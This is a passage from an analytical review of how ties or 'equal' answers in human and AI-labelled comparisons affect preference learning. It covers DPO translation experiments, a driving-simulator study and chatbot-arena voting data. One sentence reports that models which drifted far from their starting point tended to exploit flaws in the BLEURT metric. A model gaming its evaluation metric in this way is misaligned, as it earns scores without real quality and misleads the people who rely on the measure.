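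Forcing a choice on the tied pairs lowered the Chinese–English score from 67.1 to 66.6, a loss of about a tenth of the gain from preference training, which had started at 61.6. Treating the pairs as ties avoided this loss, but the best score was no higher than with discarding them. With 256 summaries, a win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the best win rates are too close to rank.

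The tie-aware models reached the same translation score as the others but moved less than half as far from the starting model. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit because models that moved very far tended to exploit flaws in BLEURT.

The French results are less favourable to the tie-aware models than the BLEURT scores suggest. All the methods scored about 76.5 on BLEURT, the measure used to produce the training pairs. But with β at 0.5 or more, the Rao–Kupper models produced translations 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the references and scored 24 to 31 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a reference. Plain DPO without ties scored 37 to 39 on BLEU over a similar range of β.

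Training with ties showed a clearer advantage when Chen and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise new ties, using 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs held out from training. With β at 0.1 and ties classified using Rao and Kupper's model, the model trained without ties recognised 33% of the tied pairs and the Rao–Kupper model recognised 72%. The Rao–Kupper model did worse on the clear pairs, with 75% against 87%. The model trained without ties also assigned very large reward gaps to tied pairs, with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with an average gap of 8.2 on clear pairs. For the Rao–Kupper model, these figures were 1.3 and 2.9.

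Leaving out ties can thus produce a model that confidently predicts differences that do not exist, even if its best output is just as good. This matters little if a planner has one clearly superior option. But if a planner adds up several kinds of reward, false gaps between equally good options could outweigh real but smaller gaps between others.

### What a language model learns from ties alone

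Liu, Ge and Zhu had two language models, Llama and Qwen, look for ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses. The annotators had been required to pick a winner every time. Llama judged 847 of the pairs equally good and Qwen 3,553, so the ties depended heavily on which model did the labelling. They then trained a smaller model on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, once with plain DPO and once with Rao and Kupper's model. The language model that had not labelled the ties judged the results.

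The tie-aware version did better as the share of ties in the training data rose. With Llama's ties, it won more than half of the comparisons whenever ties made up more than 20% of the data. With Qwen's ties, it did slightly worse, and Liu, Ge and Zhu suspect that Qwen labelled responses equal too often. The advantage was clear in both cases when the training data were all ties.

That last result is evidence against forcing choices on near-equal pairs, but it doesn't show that a model learns anything from ties. DPO starts with a model identical to its reference model, so the implicit reward gap of every pair is 0. A tie produces no gradient at a gap of 0, so a model trained only on ties should not change, apart from numerical noise. Plain DPO, meanwhile, was trained on the annotators' choices between responses that Llama or Qwen rated equally good. The comparison therefore shows that leaving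 a model alone is better than training it on nearly arbitrary choices.

The same effect probably explains part of the smaller distances that Chen and colleagues found. In language-model training, a tie trains the model to keep the relative probabilities of two responses as they were. A reward model for driving starts from random weights rather than a trusted model, so keeping it close to its starting point would not help.

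A tie-aware loss also changes what the model learns from strict preferences. Liu, Ge and Zhu applied a correction derived from Rao and Kupper's model to the original dataset, which had no ties, and this alone was enough to win 54% to 56% of the decided comparisons against plain DPO. The same effect may explain some of the advantage in the experiments with ties.

They also ran a simulation with a known reward, which let them measure the error in the fitted reward gaps directly. Rao and Kupper's model reduced the average error by 0.021 when δ was 0.69 and by 0.035 when δ was 2.3. Under their theory, the bias from ignoring ties is at most 0.22 and 1.62 in these two cases, so the measured improvement was a small fraction of the worst case. Either most gaps were too small for the bias to matter, or other errors in the neural network were much larger.

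Later work has focused on which ties to add rather than whether to add them. Moya and colleagues tested their rule for selecting ties on simple log-linear models, neural networks and large language models. In all three, the selected ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties. DROPe picks its pairs at random, so many of its ties will have no effect.

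### When a tie replaces a useful answer

Grillo and Zappalà's *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (September 2026) measured how much ties hurt learning when the learner does not use them. It proposes a way to learn how someone values alternatives that differ on several criteria. In each session, the person sorts a few alternatives from worst to best and puts blank cards between neighbours to show how large the difference between them is. If the person cannot separate two alternatives, both go on the same level.

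The learner gets one observation for each step between levels. When two alternatives are on the same level, the method only averages their features and compares that average with the next level. The tie itself produces no observation, so the learner gets one fewer than if the two alternatives were on different levels.

Grillo and Zappalà simulated people who saw three of ten alternatives in each session and treated alternatives as equal if their true values differed by less than a threshold. As this threshold rose from 0 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of alternatives that the method fitting a single best model placed at exactly the right rank fell from 0.418 to 0.335. Guessing would give 0.1. The accuracy of a second method, which averages over many plausible models, fell from 0.354 to 0.285.

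They describe the method as robust to ties, but both versions lost about a fifth of their accuracy. It is unclear how many ties caused this drop. They report that about 37% of sessions contained a tie at the highest threshold, and that the average number of levels fell from 3 to 2.03. These figures cannot both be right. A session with three alternatives can lose at most two levels, so even if every session with a tie lost two, the average would be about 2.26.

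The simulated people could also express a small difference by ranking one alternative above another with no cards between them. They multiplied the difference in value by five and rounded it to get the number of cards, so a consistent person put no cards between two alternatives less than 0.1 apart. The highest threshold therefore turned nearly every answer of "better, but only just" into a tie. For the quarter of simulated people who never made a mistake, the learner lost an answer that was certain to be right with each of these ties.

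This result is consistent with the experiments of Bıyık and colleagues, who also found that discarding ties usually wastes information. Their experiments did not compare discarded ties with strict answers that follow a slight but real preference. Here, the strict answers were more useful, as in the calculation for two close gaps with a high threshold. This suggests that a questionnaire should offer "slightly better" as well as "equal", provided that people's slight preferences are reliable.

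Over all 768 configurations that Grillo and Zappalà simulated, using cards to express the size of differences raised the share of correct ranks from 0.189 with the order alone to 0.212. The advantage shrank as the simulated people became less consistent.

### Ties that are never wrong

In nearly all of these experiments, the ties are accurate by construction. B-Pref's equal teacher calls two segments equal only if their rewards differ by no more than the threshold. Grillo and Zappalà add noise to the order and the cards, but merge alternatives according to their true values. Chen and colleagues chose their translation ties with the same quality measure they later used to judge the results. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users sometimes report a tie despite a large gap, but exactly as often as the learner's model predicts.

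B-Pref's simulated teacher that makes mistakes would not fill this gap. It makes a mistake by swapping the labels of the two segments, which has no effect when both labels are 0.5. It can therefore prefer the wrong segment, but it cannot overlook a difference and label the segments equal.

People can overlook a difference between the two options, or press "equal" because they are tired. They may also judge something other than the summed reward. This mismatch doesn't arise with a simulated teacher, which sums the same reward that the reward model is trained to learn.

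Careless ties could reverse the results. Suppose a person follows the Bradley–Terry model, but on one pair in ten presses "equal" without looking properly, whatever the reward gap between the clips. Discarding these answers only loses data, because the remaining answers still favour the better clip in the right proportion. Labelling them 0.5 instead shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.89 and a true gap of 4 to 2.65. The largest gaps shrink most, and in driving these are likely to include the gap between a clip that stays on the road and one that leaves it.

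## An experiment with real users in a driving simulator

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the equal answer with ties reported by a person instead of a program. They compared four kinds of feedback in the game Car Racing: sparse labels (DROS), comparisons without an equal answer (DROP), comparisons with an equal answer (DROPe), and comparisons with safety questions (DROPJ). Comparisons led to higher scores than sparse labels, and the safety questions kept the car off the grass. Adding the equal answer made no statistically significant difference to the car's score or safety.

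### The task and the people

Each test drive lasts 1,000 steps on a new random track. The return adds 10 points for each new tile and subtracts 1 for each step on the grass or kerb, so it is a poor measure of safety on its own. The grass rate is the share of steps that the car spends on the grass or kerb.

Each model made ten test drives. For an upper limit, Kazantzidis and colleagues also trained a conventional reinforcement learning agent, DRQV2, on the true score. It reached an average return of about 2,800, but drove on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps during training.

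The "real users" were the researchers themselves, who provided the data between May and September 2024 (Kazantzidis, 2025, *Data for 'Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications'*). They knew the rules well because they had written them, and they knew which method their answers were for. Other people might use an equal button more carelessly or more often.

The dataset contains one set of 600 pairs for this game, with a file of answers for each of DROP, DROPe and DROPJ. All three methods therefore used the same clips, and the choice of clips cannot explain a difference between them. However, someone who judges the same 600 pairs several times may remember some of them or become more consistent with practice.

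### When to press "Equally" and when to skip

Kazantzidis and colleagues fixed in advance which answer each kind of pair should get.

| What the two clips show | DROP | DROPe |
|---|---|---|
| One car stays on the road, the other is on the grass for part or all of the clip | Prefer the car on the road | Prefer the car on the road |
| Both stay on the road, but one goes further or takes a sharp turn | Prefer that car | Prefer that car |
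| Both stay on the road, go about as far and take no difficult turn | Skip | Equal |
| Both drive onto the grass, both stay on it, or both return from it | Skip | Equal |
| One stays on the grass, the other drives onto it | Skip | Equal |
| One returns to the road, the other stays on the grass or drives onto it | Skip | Skip |
| Artefacts make the answer unclear | Skip | Skip |

DROP and DROPe differ only on the pairs that DROPe treats as equal. In ilkaza's *DROPJ*, the public code for the experiment, a single setting switches between the two methods. The experiment therefore compares training on ties with dropping them, rather than with forcing users to choose.

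These rules also define "equal" differently from the threshold model, because two clips in the same category can be equal even if their rewards are far apart. Suppose one car drives well for 15 steps and then spends five on the grass. At the pace of the best DROPe drives, it would earn about 37 points for new tiles and lose 5 for the grass. A car that stays on the grass for all 20 steps loses 20 points. The gap is about 52 points, slightly more than the gap between a clean drive and a parked car. Yet under these rules the two cars that go on the grass tie, while the clean drive is clearly preferred to the parked car.

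The skip rule for cars returning to the road also discards useful information, because most people would presumably prefer a car that gets back onto the road to one that stays on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues had users skip such pairs because they did not want to reward a clip with unsafe steps and thought that calling the pair equal could mislead the reward model. The model therefore has to learn the value of returning from comparisons in which one of the cars never left the road.

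### How long the answers took

The table gives the average time per answer, the number of answers used for each method's best model, and the total time. The last column is the number of answers per minute multiplied by the most information one answer could convey.

| Method | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes | Ceiling, bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROS | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 | 57 |
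| DROP | 7.09 | 500 | 59 | 8.5 |
| DROPe | 7.36 | 500 | 62 | 13 |
| DROPJ | 7.88 | 500 | 66 | 18 |

A person can give about 36 sparse labels a minute, each carrying up to 1.58 bits, for a maximum of about 57 bits a minute. The maximum for DROP is based on one bit per comparison, and the maximum for DROPJ is based on five possible preference labels.

The labeller took on average only 0.27 seconds longer per answer with DROPe, which has the equal button, than with DROP. Individual answer times had standard deviations of five to six seconds, so with about 500 answers per method, chance could easily produce a difference this small. A second labeller, who answered only some of the pairs for these two methods, averaged 6.39 seconds with DROP and 7.48 with DROPe.

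### Why comparisons beat sparse labels

After about 20 minutes, all three comparison methods had a considerably higher return than DROS for the same feedback time. A person can give about 720 sparse labels or 165 comparisons in that time, so DROP overtook DROS with less than a sixth of DROS's theoretical capacity.

Most of the capacity of sparse labels goes unused because neighbouring labels are usually the same. If the label changes at most once per segment, sparse labels can carry at most 6 bits a minute instead of 57, which is less than DROP's 8.5.

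Comparisons also cover far more driving. Each comparison shows 40 steps, so a person sees more than 300 steps a minute, compared with 36 with sparse labels. The feedback on each step is much less specific, but the reward model learns about more situations.

Another possible reason is that the comparisons contained fewer errors. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, give either scores or comparisons. In a variety of tasks, comparisons were less noisy than scores and typically faster to give, but each one usually provided less information. When the comparisons were accurate enough, they led to smaller errors overall.

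*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives a condition for this, assuming normally distributed noise and equal numbers of scores and comparisons. Comparisons have the lower worst-case error when

$$b_u(\sigma, B)\,\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison and σ_c that of the noise in a score. B limits how far apart the true values can be, and b_u is a factor that depends on σ and B. The choice does not depend on the number of items or measurements.

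In the driving experiment, unlike in this setting, a person could give more than four sparse labels in the time of one comparison. The errors in those labels are probably not independent, because someone who misjudges in one frame whether the car has reached a new tile, which the simulator blurs, will probably misjudge it in the next few. If the errors were independent, averaging four labels would divide the variance of the noise by four, which would favour sparse labels.

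DROS had a lower return even though its reward constants were exactly the ones in the test score. The comparison methods had to learn from the answers how to weigh progress against time on the grass.

DROS and the comparison methods differed in more than the kind of feedback, however. Sparse labels came from 50-step segments and comparisons from 20-step segments. The planner looked 25 steps ahead with DROS and 15 with the others, because short trials had suggested that these horizons worked best. The reward models also had different architectures. The comparison methods did better as complete systems, but some of their advantage could come from these other differences.

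Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the differences between DROS and DROPJ for significance and found p = 0.0002 for the return and p = 0.0149 for the grass rate. With ten drives each, a p-value as low as 0.0002 means that DROPJ had the higher return in more than 90% of the possible pairings of a DROPJ drive with a DROS drive. They do not report tests of DROS against DROP or DROPe, but both ranked above DROPJ in return, so they very probably beat DROS too.

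The evidence against ReQueST is less consistent. The conference paper by Kazantzidis and colleagues reports a significant difference in return for all their methods, but the extended version does not support this for DROS and gives no p-values for the comparison methods.

### Did the equal answer help?

Kazantzidis and colleagues first tested for any difference among DROP, DROPe and DROPJ, and found differences in both the return (p = 0.008) and the grass rate (p = 0.0029). They then compared each pair of methods with Dunn's test, which uses the average rank of the drives, and corrected the p-values for the three comparisons.

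| Comparison | p-value, return | p-value, grass rate |
|---|---|---|
| DROP and DROPe | 0.1775 | 0.4905 |
| DROP and DROPJ | 0.1624 | 0.0036 |
| DROPe and DROPJ | 0.0058 | 0.0215 |

DROPe did not differ significantly from DROP on either measure. The comparison between them has the largest of the three p-values in each column, and this method of correction leaves the largest p-value unchanged, so the differences would not have been significant without the correction either.

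The p-values also imply which method ranked higher. For the return, undoing the correction gives differences in average rank of about 1.3, 1.7 and 3.1 standard errors, in the order of the table. The first two roughly add up to the third, so DROP's average rank must lie between those of DROPe and DROPJ. Since DROPe had a higher return than DROPJ, it also ranked above DROP. The same calculation for the grass rate puts DROPe 0.7 standard errors below DROP, which means slightly less time on the grass. Both differences between DROPe and DROP favour the equal answer, but chance often produces differences this small.

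An experiment of this size could have reliably detected only a large benefit. With ten drives per method, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Kazantzidis and colleagues give the standard deviation of the returns for only one model, a DROPJ model, where it was 255 points. If the returns of DROP and DROPe varied as much, the equal answer would have had to change the return by about 340 points, or 14% of DROPe's return, to be detected reliably. In the worked example with three possible reward gaps, using ties instead of discarding them added only about 8% more information per question. This experiment could easily miss a real gain of that order.

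The tests also account only for random variation between the ten drives. The dataset lists one file of trained reward models for each comparison method, apparently a single ensemble of three networks. If Kazantzidis and colleagues had trained DROP again on the same answers but with different random starting weights, its return might have changed by more than the difference between DROP and DROPe. More test drives would not measure this variation, because they would all use the same reward model.

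The researchers also chose the best model for each method by its return and grass rate in test drives. This makes the best results look somewhat better than they would on new drives. It probably has little effect on the comparison between DROP and DROPe, since they chose the models with 500 comparisons for both.

### Do the 500 comparisons include skips?

The 500 comparisons almost certainly include the pairs that the labeller skipped. There were only 600 pairs, and in DROPJ two people both skipped 172 of them, so neither could have answered more than 428. No DROPJ model could therefore have been trained on 500 answered pairs. Kazantzidis and colleagues also write that they increased the number of comparisons in a harder version of the game partly because the labeller had to skip more of them.

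The breakdown of the two people's answers implies that the original labeller answered between 390 and 428 of the 600 pairs. If the same proportion of the 500 pairs were answered, DROPJ's best model learned from about 325 to 357 answers. DROPe had similar rules for skipping, so it probably had about as many. DROP had fewer because the labeller also skipped every tie.

Giving DROP and DROPe the same number of pairs makes the comparison fairer. DROP discards ties, so it trains on fewer answers. If both had trained on 500 usable answers, the labeller would have had to judge more pairs for DROP, and the result would not have reflected the data lost to ties. Strikingly, DROP still did about as well with less data, although it is unclear how much less because neither paper reports how many times the labeller pressed "Equally".

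The answers and code are public, so anyone could investigate this further without collecting new answers. Counting the ties in DROPe's file would show how much data DROP lost. Training twenty reward models for each method, with different random starting weights, would show whether DROPe's small lead is more than chance. Replacing each tie with a coin toss would simulate forcing indifferent people to choose, which the experiment did not do.

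### Safety reasons and the cost of caution

DROPJ gives preferences between two safe clips a weaker label than preferences based on safety. The labeller took about half a second longer per pair with DROPJ than with DROPe.

DROPJ had an average return of 2,097 and a grass rate of 0.000, while DROPe had 2,423 and 0.063. The DROPe figures come from a version of DROPJ that uses equally strong labels for both kinds of preference, which makes it effectively equivalent to DROPe. A grass rate of 0.063 means 63 steps on the grass per drive, or about two seconds out of 30. DROPJ's rate rounds to zero, so the car spent fewer than five steps on the grass across all ten drives.

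Under the scoring rule, the DROPe car covered about 249 tiles per drive and the DROPJ car about 210. The DROPJ car therefore covered 16% less distance, but it avoided nearly all the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that the DROPJ car slowed down carefully for turns, while the others often failed to slow down and briefly left the road or spun out. They recommend DROP or DROPe for something like a race and DROPJ for a city centre.

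Both differences between DROPe and DROPJ were statistically significant, unlike those between DROPe and DROP. Knowing which preferences were about safety thus had a clearer effect than knowing which pairs were equal. But this comparison also used only one trained model per method.

Kazantzidis and colleagues then tried other label strengths with the same 500 pairs. The table shows four of the 16 combinations in the conference paper.

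| Label for ordinary preferences | Label for safety preferences | Mean return | Grass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2,034 | 0.011 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 446 | 0.475 |

Lowering the label for ordinary preferences from 1 to 0.9 reduced the score by nearly 400 points, but lowering it to 0.75 caused no further drop. A steady trade-off would have produced a gradual decline, so the uneven pattern may well reflect luck in training individual models.

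In the last row, the car spent almost half its time on the grass. This is surprising, because the labels contain the same preferences as those in the first row and give neither kind priority. A label of 0.6 penalises any predicted reward gap above about 0.4, even between clean driving and a long stretch on the grass. It also makes it easier for a few wrong or tied answers to cancel out a correct preference. A uniformly smaller reward would not explain the result, since the planner only ranks manoeuvres. Because of these effects of the 0.6 label, weak labels need some care even when the person's answers are good.

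### Harder roads and obstacles

The DROPJ car was also cautious on unfamiliar roads. When Kazantzidis and colleagues made the road narrower, the DROPe car could not stay on it without changes to the planner, while the DROPJ car tried to stay on the road even where it barely fitted. It usually did the same on very sharp turns, sometimes by stopping. Both kinds of reward model depended on colour. Changing the colour of only the road or only the grass had little effect, but changing both made the driving much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues report these observations without figures.

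The researchers also built a harder game with potholes and other cars, and asked the labeller to name the most serious hazard in each pair. Each answer took an average of 8.66 seconds with potholes alone and 9.07 seconds with both hazards. The labeller therefore spent about 2.4 hours on the 1,000 comparisons for the pothole version and 3.8 hours on the 1,500 for the version with both.

With potholes but no other cars on the road, weaker labels for ordinary preferences reduced the time on the grass and the number of potholes hit. They also raised the return, because the car got stuck less often. With other cars added, neither weaker nor stronger labels were clearly better, since weaker labels led to fewer collisions but more potholes hit and more time on the grass.

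Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that this happened because some ordinary preferences were really about safety. The labeller had marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it had not hit anything by the end. Under DROPJ's rules, such a clip is safe, so the preference gets the weaker label. A person who sees only half a second of driving has to judge what will happen next, and asking whether the clip itself is safe does not capture that judgement.

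When the researchers lowered the label for collisions with cars from 1 to 0.98, the car also hit slightly more potholes, because collisions often pushed it into one. The effect of changing one label is therefore hard to predict when one kind of accident can cause another.

### Wrong answers

To test how much human error matters, Kazantzidis and colleagues changed some of the answers and retrained the models. They distinguished critical pairs, in which at least one car is unsafe, from non-critical pairs, in which both cars stay on the road.

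Changing 60% of the non-critical answers at random considerably lowered the returns of DROP and DROPe. DROPJ's return fell less, and its grass rate stayed close to zero. Its labels should have this effect, since a wrong answer about two safe clips can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas in DROP and DROPe it can move the label from 0 to 1.

Errors on critical pairs were much more harmful. DROPJ's grass rate remained fairly good with 10% of these answers wrong, but its driving became very poor beyond 15%. The performance of DROP and DROPe also fell sharply.

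The two percentages correspond to similar numbers of wrong answers. If the 500 pairs had the same mix as the full set of 600, about 86 were non-critical and 271 were critical. Sixty percent of the non-critical pairs is about 50 wrong answers, and 15% of the critical pairs is about 40. DROPJ therefore tolerated around 50 mistakes about which safe drive was better, but failed with around 40 mistakes about which drive was safe.

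This test provides little evidence about whether equal answers make a reward model more robust. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the answers to the same pairs for every method, but DROP had no answers to change for the pairs it skipped. DROP may therefore have received fewer wrong answers than DROPe. They also mixed all kinds of error together, so the effect of carelessly pressing "Equally" on a pair with an obvious difference remains unknown.

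The researchers propose a check that could catch such mistakes. It uses several reward models trained on answers known to be correct. If a new answer is too far from the models' average prediction, or if their predictions differ too much from each other, the program prompts the person to look again. Suppose the models predict a 98% chance that the person will prefer the first clip, and the person presses "Equally". The label of 0.5 is 0.48 away from the prediction, far outside the tolerances of 0.01 to 0.1 that the researchers found useful. In a preliminary test on deliberately corrupted answers, the check easily found clear mistakes. But the researchers ran it only after the experiment, so it did not prevent mistakes in the original answers. The check could also pressure people to agree with the models' predictions when those are wrong.

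### A second opinion

Another person with a similar understanding of the rules judged all 600 pairs for DROPJ. The two labellers disagreed on six of the 293 critical pairs they both answered (about 2%) and on 22 of the 97 non-critical pairs they both answered (about 23%).

Skipping lowers both figures, because either person could decline to judge a doubtful pair. Counting pairs that only one of them skipped as disagreements raises the rates to 12% and 27%. Typical difficult cases were a car that took a turn narrowly, drove close to the grass, or veered towards it and quickly corrected.

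The gap between critical and non-critical pairs matters for the "equal" answer. In a critical pair, the answers about safety determine the label, so the labellers only have to recognise whether a car leaves the road. In a non-critical pair, they have to decide whether one car went far enough ahead, or took a difficult enough turn, to be better, and people can draw the line between "better" and "equal" in different places. Kazantzidis and colleagues do not report how many of the 22 disagreements were between "equal" and a preference rather than between opposite preferences. Opposite preferences would be more worrying, because the labels would push the reward gap in opposite directions.

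The disagreements had little effect on DROPJ. The model trained on the second labeller's answers had an average return of 2,086, which did not differ significantly from the original model's (p = 0.677). The car never touched the grass, but it drove close to the edge of the road slightly more often, probably because the second labeller was more willing to call borderline clips safe.

Both models learned from the same simulated play and the same pairs of clips, so the agreement does not show that another person could have supplied equally useful driving. The second labeller judged only some of the pairs for DROP and DROPe, to check the answer times, so the comparison between training on ties and dropping them was not tested in this way with a second person's labels.

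## Equal answers in records of human comparisons

In the driving experiment, the labeller had written rules for when to call two clips equal. Most people who compare clips or chatbot answers have no such rules and decide for themselves when to press the "equal" button. Records of their answers show how often they press it and for what sort of pair, but reveal much less about what they mean by it. That meaning determines whether a reward model should learn from the answer.

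### Four meanings of "equal"

| What the person means | Example | Should training pull the two rewards together? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no difference in value | Two cars drive cleanly down the same straight road and cover the same distance | Yes |
| Any difference is too small to notice | One car finishes a hand's breadth further on | Roughly |
| The clips are good in different ways and hard to compare | One car is faster, the other keeps further from the edge | Only as a compromise |
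| The person did not look closely | One car touches the kerb for a moment and the person misses it | No |

All four cases get the same preference label, 0.5. When the difference between two clips is too small to notice, this label is slightly wrong, and such errors can add up. A full drive in Car Racing is as long as 50 clips, so an unnoticed difference of 0.2 points per clip adds up to 10 points, the value of one new tile. That is a minor difference in a game where good drives score over 2,000.

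Options that are hard to compare cause more trouble than equal options. One can tell the two cases apart by improving one option slightly and asking again. If a fast drive and a careful drive are equally good, a slightly faster version of the fast drive should be better than the careful one. If the person still cannot choose, the original two drives were not equal. No reward function can fit all of this person's answers, because the two ties require both fast drives to have the same reward as the careful one, but the person prefers the slightly faster version to the original fast drive.

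Giving all three drives similar rewards may still be the least bad option, since a planner would then treat any of them as acceptable. But using the label this way also fixes how much safety can be traded for speed, which the person never stated.

Equal answers are probably common when people compare complex work. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, points out that people's preferences between computer programs depend on readability, maintainability, efficiency and interface design, even when they can run both programs and see whether they work.

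One remedy is to ask about each quality separately. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) gives counts for 13,952 comparisons between written arguments, each judged on three qualities. People called 14.4% of the pairs equal in logic, 15.6% in dialectic (roughly, how much an argument helps to settle the issue) and 17.6% in rhetoric. There were 448 more ties in rhetoric than in logic, so at least 448 pairs were equal in rhetoric but had a winner in logic, which a single overall "equal" would have hidden.

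### "Same" and "can't tell" in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues asked people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van moving three steps across a grid. For each pair, subjects could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and each move costs 1, or 2 on brick. The researchers explained these numbers as dollars and let the subjects drive the van before judging any clips. Each subject judged 40 to 50 pairs.

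The researchers gave "same" a preference label of 0.5 and left out every "can't tell". They do not report how often people used either answer. The 50 subjects in the final dataset should have judged between 2,000 and 2,500 pairs, but the dataset contains only 1,812 answers. If all the missing answers were "can't tell", people used that option for between 9% and 28% of pairs. This range is rough because some subjects may not have finished. The dataset is public, so anyone could count the "same" answers. The 1,812 answers cover 1,245 different pairs, so some pairs have more than one answer, and these could be used to check whether people agree about which clips are the same.

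Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people and discarded the data from 93 of them. They removed 58 people for doing badly on a quiz about the task, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The second check can only detect careless preferences, so someone who passed the quiz and pressed "same" for every pair would have stayed in the data. The remaining "same" answers may therefore be less reliable than the remaining preferences.

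A reward model can learn the wrong rewards even from a careful answer of "same" if it makes the wrong assumption about how people compare. The subjects seemed to compare each van's moves with the best ones available rather than add up its rewards (the average losses were 0.57 and 0.62 respectively, where pure guessing gives 0.69). Suppose two vans each take their best route, but one route crosses three brick cells and the other follows ordinary road. A person who judges vans against their best available moves would answer "same", although the rewards add up to −6 and −3. A model that assumes people compare sums would learn from this answer that brick is no worse than ordinary road.

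### How often people call chatbots equal

Chatbot arenas have produced some of the largest records of comparisons with a tie option. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for the better answer or for a tie.

Lee analysed pairs of models in Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one side or the other). A pair's margin is the distance between one model's share of those votes and 50%. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of at most ten percentage points. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575, so people declared more ties when the two models were closer, as statistical models of ties assume.

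Lee's main analysis covers only 34 such pairs, of which six were close. The 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.29 to −0.77, so the correlation is fairly certain to be negative, but its strength is uncertain.

Even between close models, about four in five votes chose one answer over the other. These voters were not necessarily guessing, because two models can be level overall when each is clearly better on different questions. The margin between two models therefore doesn't show how two particular answers compare, which is what a reward model has to learn.

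Lee also tested how the treatment of ties affects the margins. The table shows the 10th percentile of the margins (a tenth of the pairs had a smaller margin) and the number of judgements that Lee calculates are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

| Treatment of ties | Margin, 10th percentile | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote for each side | 0.105 | 300 |
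| Counted against one fixed model | 0.093 | 385 |

(Lee's own formula, 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, gives 149, 239 and 304. The proportions are nearly the same.)

Lee concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect. When each tie is split into half a vote for each side, this result comes mostly from the way the calculation is done. If 21% of votes are ties, splitting them multiplies the margin by 0.79, which reduces it from 0.133 to 0.105. The formula then treats every vote as a full vote for one side, although half-votes vary less. After correcting for this, dropping ties and splitting them require the same number of voters, which in Lee's example is about 235 people, of whom 186 choose a side.

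Ties therefore give almost no information about which model is better, but the correlation suggests that they give some about how much better it is, and a reward model has to learn both.

### Votes that both answers are bad

Some arenas also let users vote that both answers are bad. In the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". The paper interprets "both are bad" to mean that neither answer met the voter's standard. Two answers can both fail that standard and still differ greatly in quality, for example when one is half right and the other is nonsense, so it would be unjustified to label such a vote 0.5 as if it were a tie.

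A dataset that merges the two kinds of vote would have an apparent tie rate of 35.7%, nearly twice the real one. That rate could also rise over time because users become harder to please, even if the differences between answers stay the same.

### Equal quality or an easy question?

Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. For example, Chatbot Arena's ranking counted a tie as half a win for each side, as Ameli and colleagues describe. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that draws depend more on the question than on whether the models are equally good. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly every model gets it right, so the user is likely to declare a draw whichever two models answer.

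They tested this on three public datasets with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of each, which is close to the combined rate above, so these datasets may well merge ties with "both are bad". They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating on every vote and once skipping the updates for draws. In both runs, they still predicted the draws.

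Ignoring draws improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative improvement ranged from 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system. The absolute gains were small. For example, with a Bradley–Terry rating on the dataset of search assistants, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement does not come from making fewer updates.

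Draws thus contain less information about the models' relative ability than these rating systems assume. They may still contain some information, because Tang and colleagues compared a full update with no update and did not test a smaller one.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4.1, rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions behind 3,000 votes on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If the usual draw rate is 35%, about 48% of votes on the easiest questions would be draws. The two effects probably overlap, since a question such as a simple sum is both easy and objective.

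The closeness of the two models' ratings hardly affected how likely a draw was. Only the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences stood out, and draws were still 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely there. The two datasets cover different ranges, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Lee's correlation. In Lee's median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the decisive votes. In the dataset that Tang and colleagues used for this test, the ratings correctly predicted the winner of only about 61% of decisive votes, which suggests most of the models were fairly close.

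Under the threshold model with δ = 1, the tie rate is 46% for equal options, 45% when one side wins 61% of decisive votes, and 37% when one side wins 82%. Comparisons between closely matched models should therefore show only a weak relationship between the tie rate and the split of decisive votes, even if people declare ties for exactly the reason the threshold model assumes.

The finding is a warning mainly for people who rank models. A draw on an easy question is weak evidence about which model is better in general, but it is still useful for training a reward model, which scores answers, because it is good evidence that these two answers are equally good. Similarly, two clips of clean driving on a straight road should get equal rewards, even if a viewer can't tell from them who is the better driver. The main drawback of such pairs is the time people spend comparing them, since a reward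 model will often predict similar rewards for two nearly identical clips anyway.

### Answers given without attention

In Xing's model, where β measures attention to the relevant difference, an answer given without attention (β = 0) carries no information about the reward gap Δ. Xing also derives a minimum number of answers for finding out which option is better when the size of the gap is known:

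$$n \ge \frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta\Delta \tanh(\beta\Delta/2)}$$

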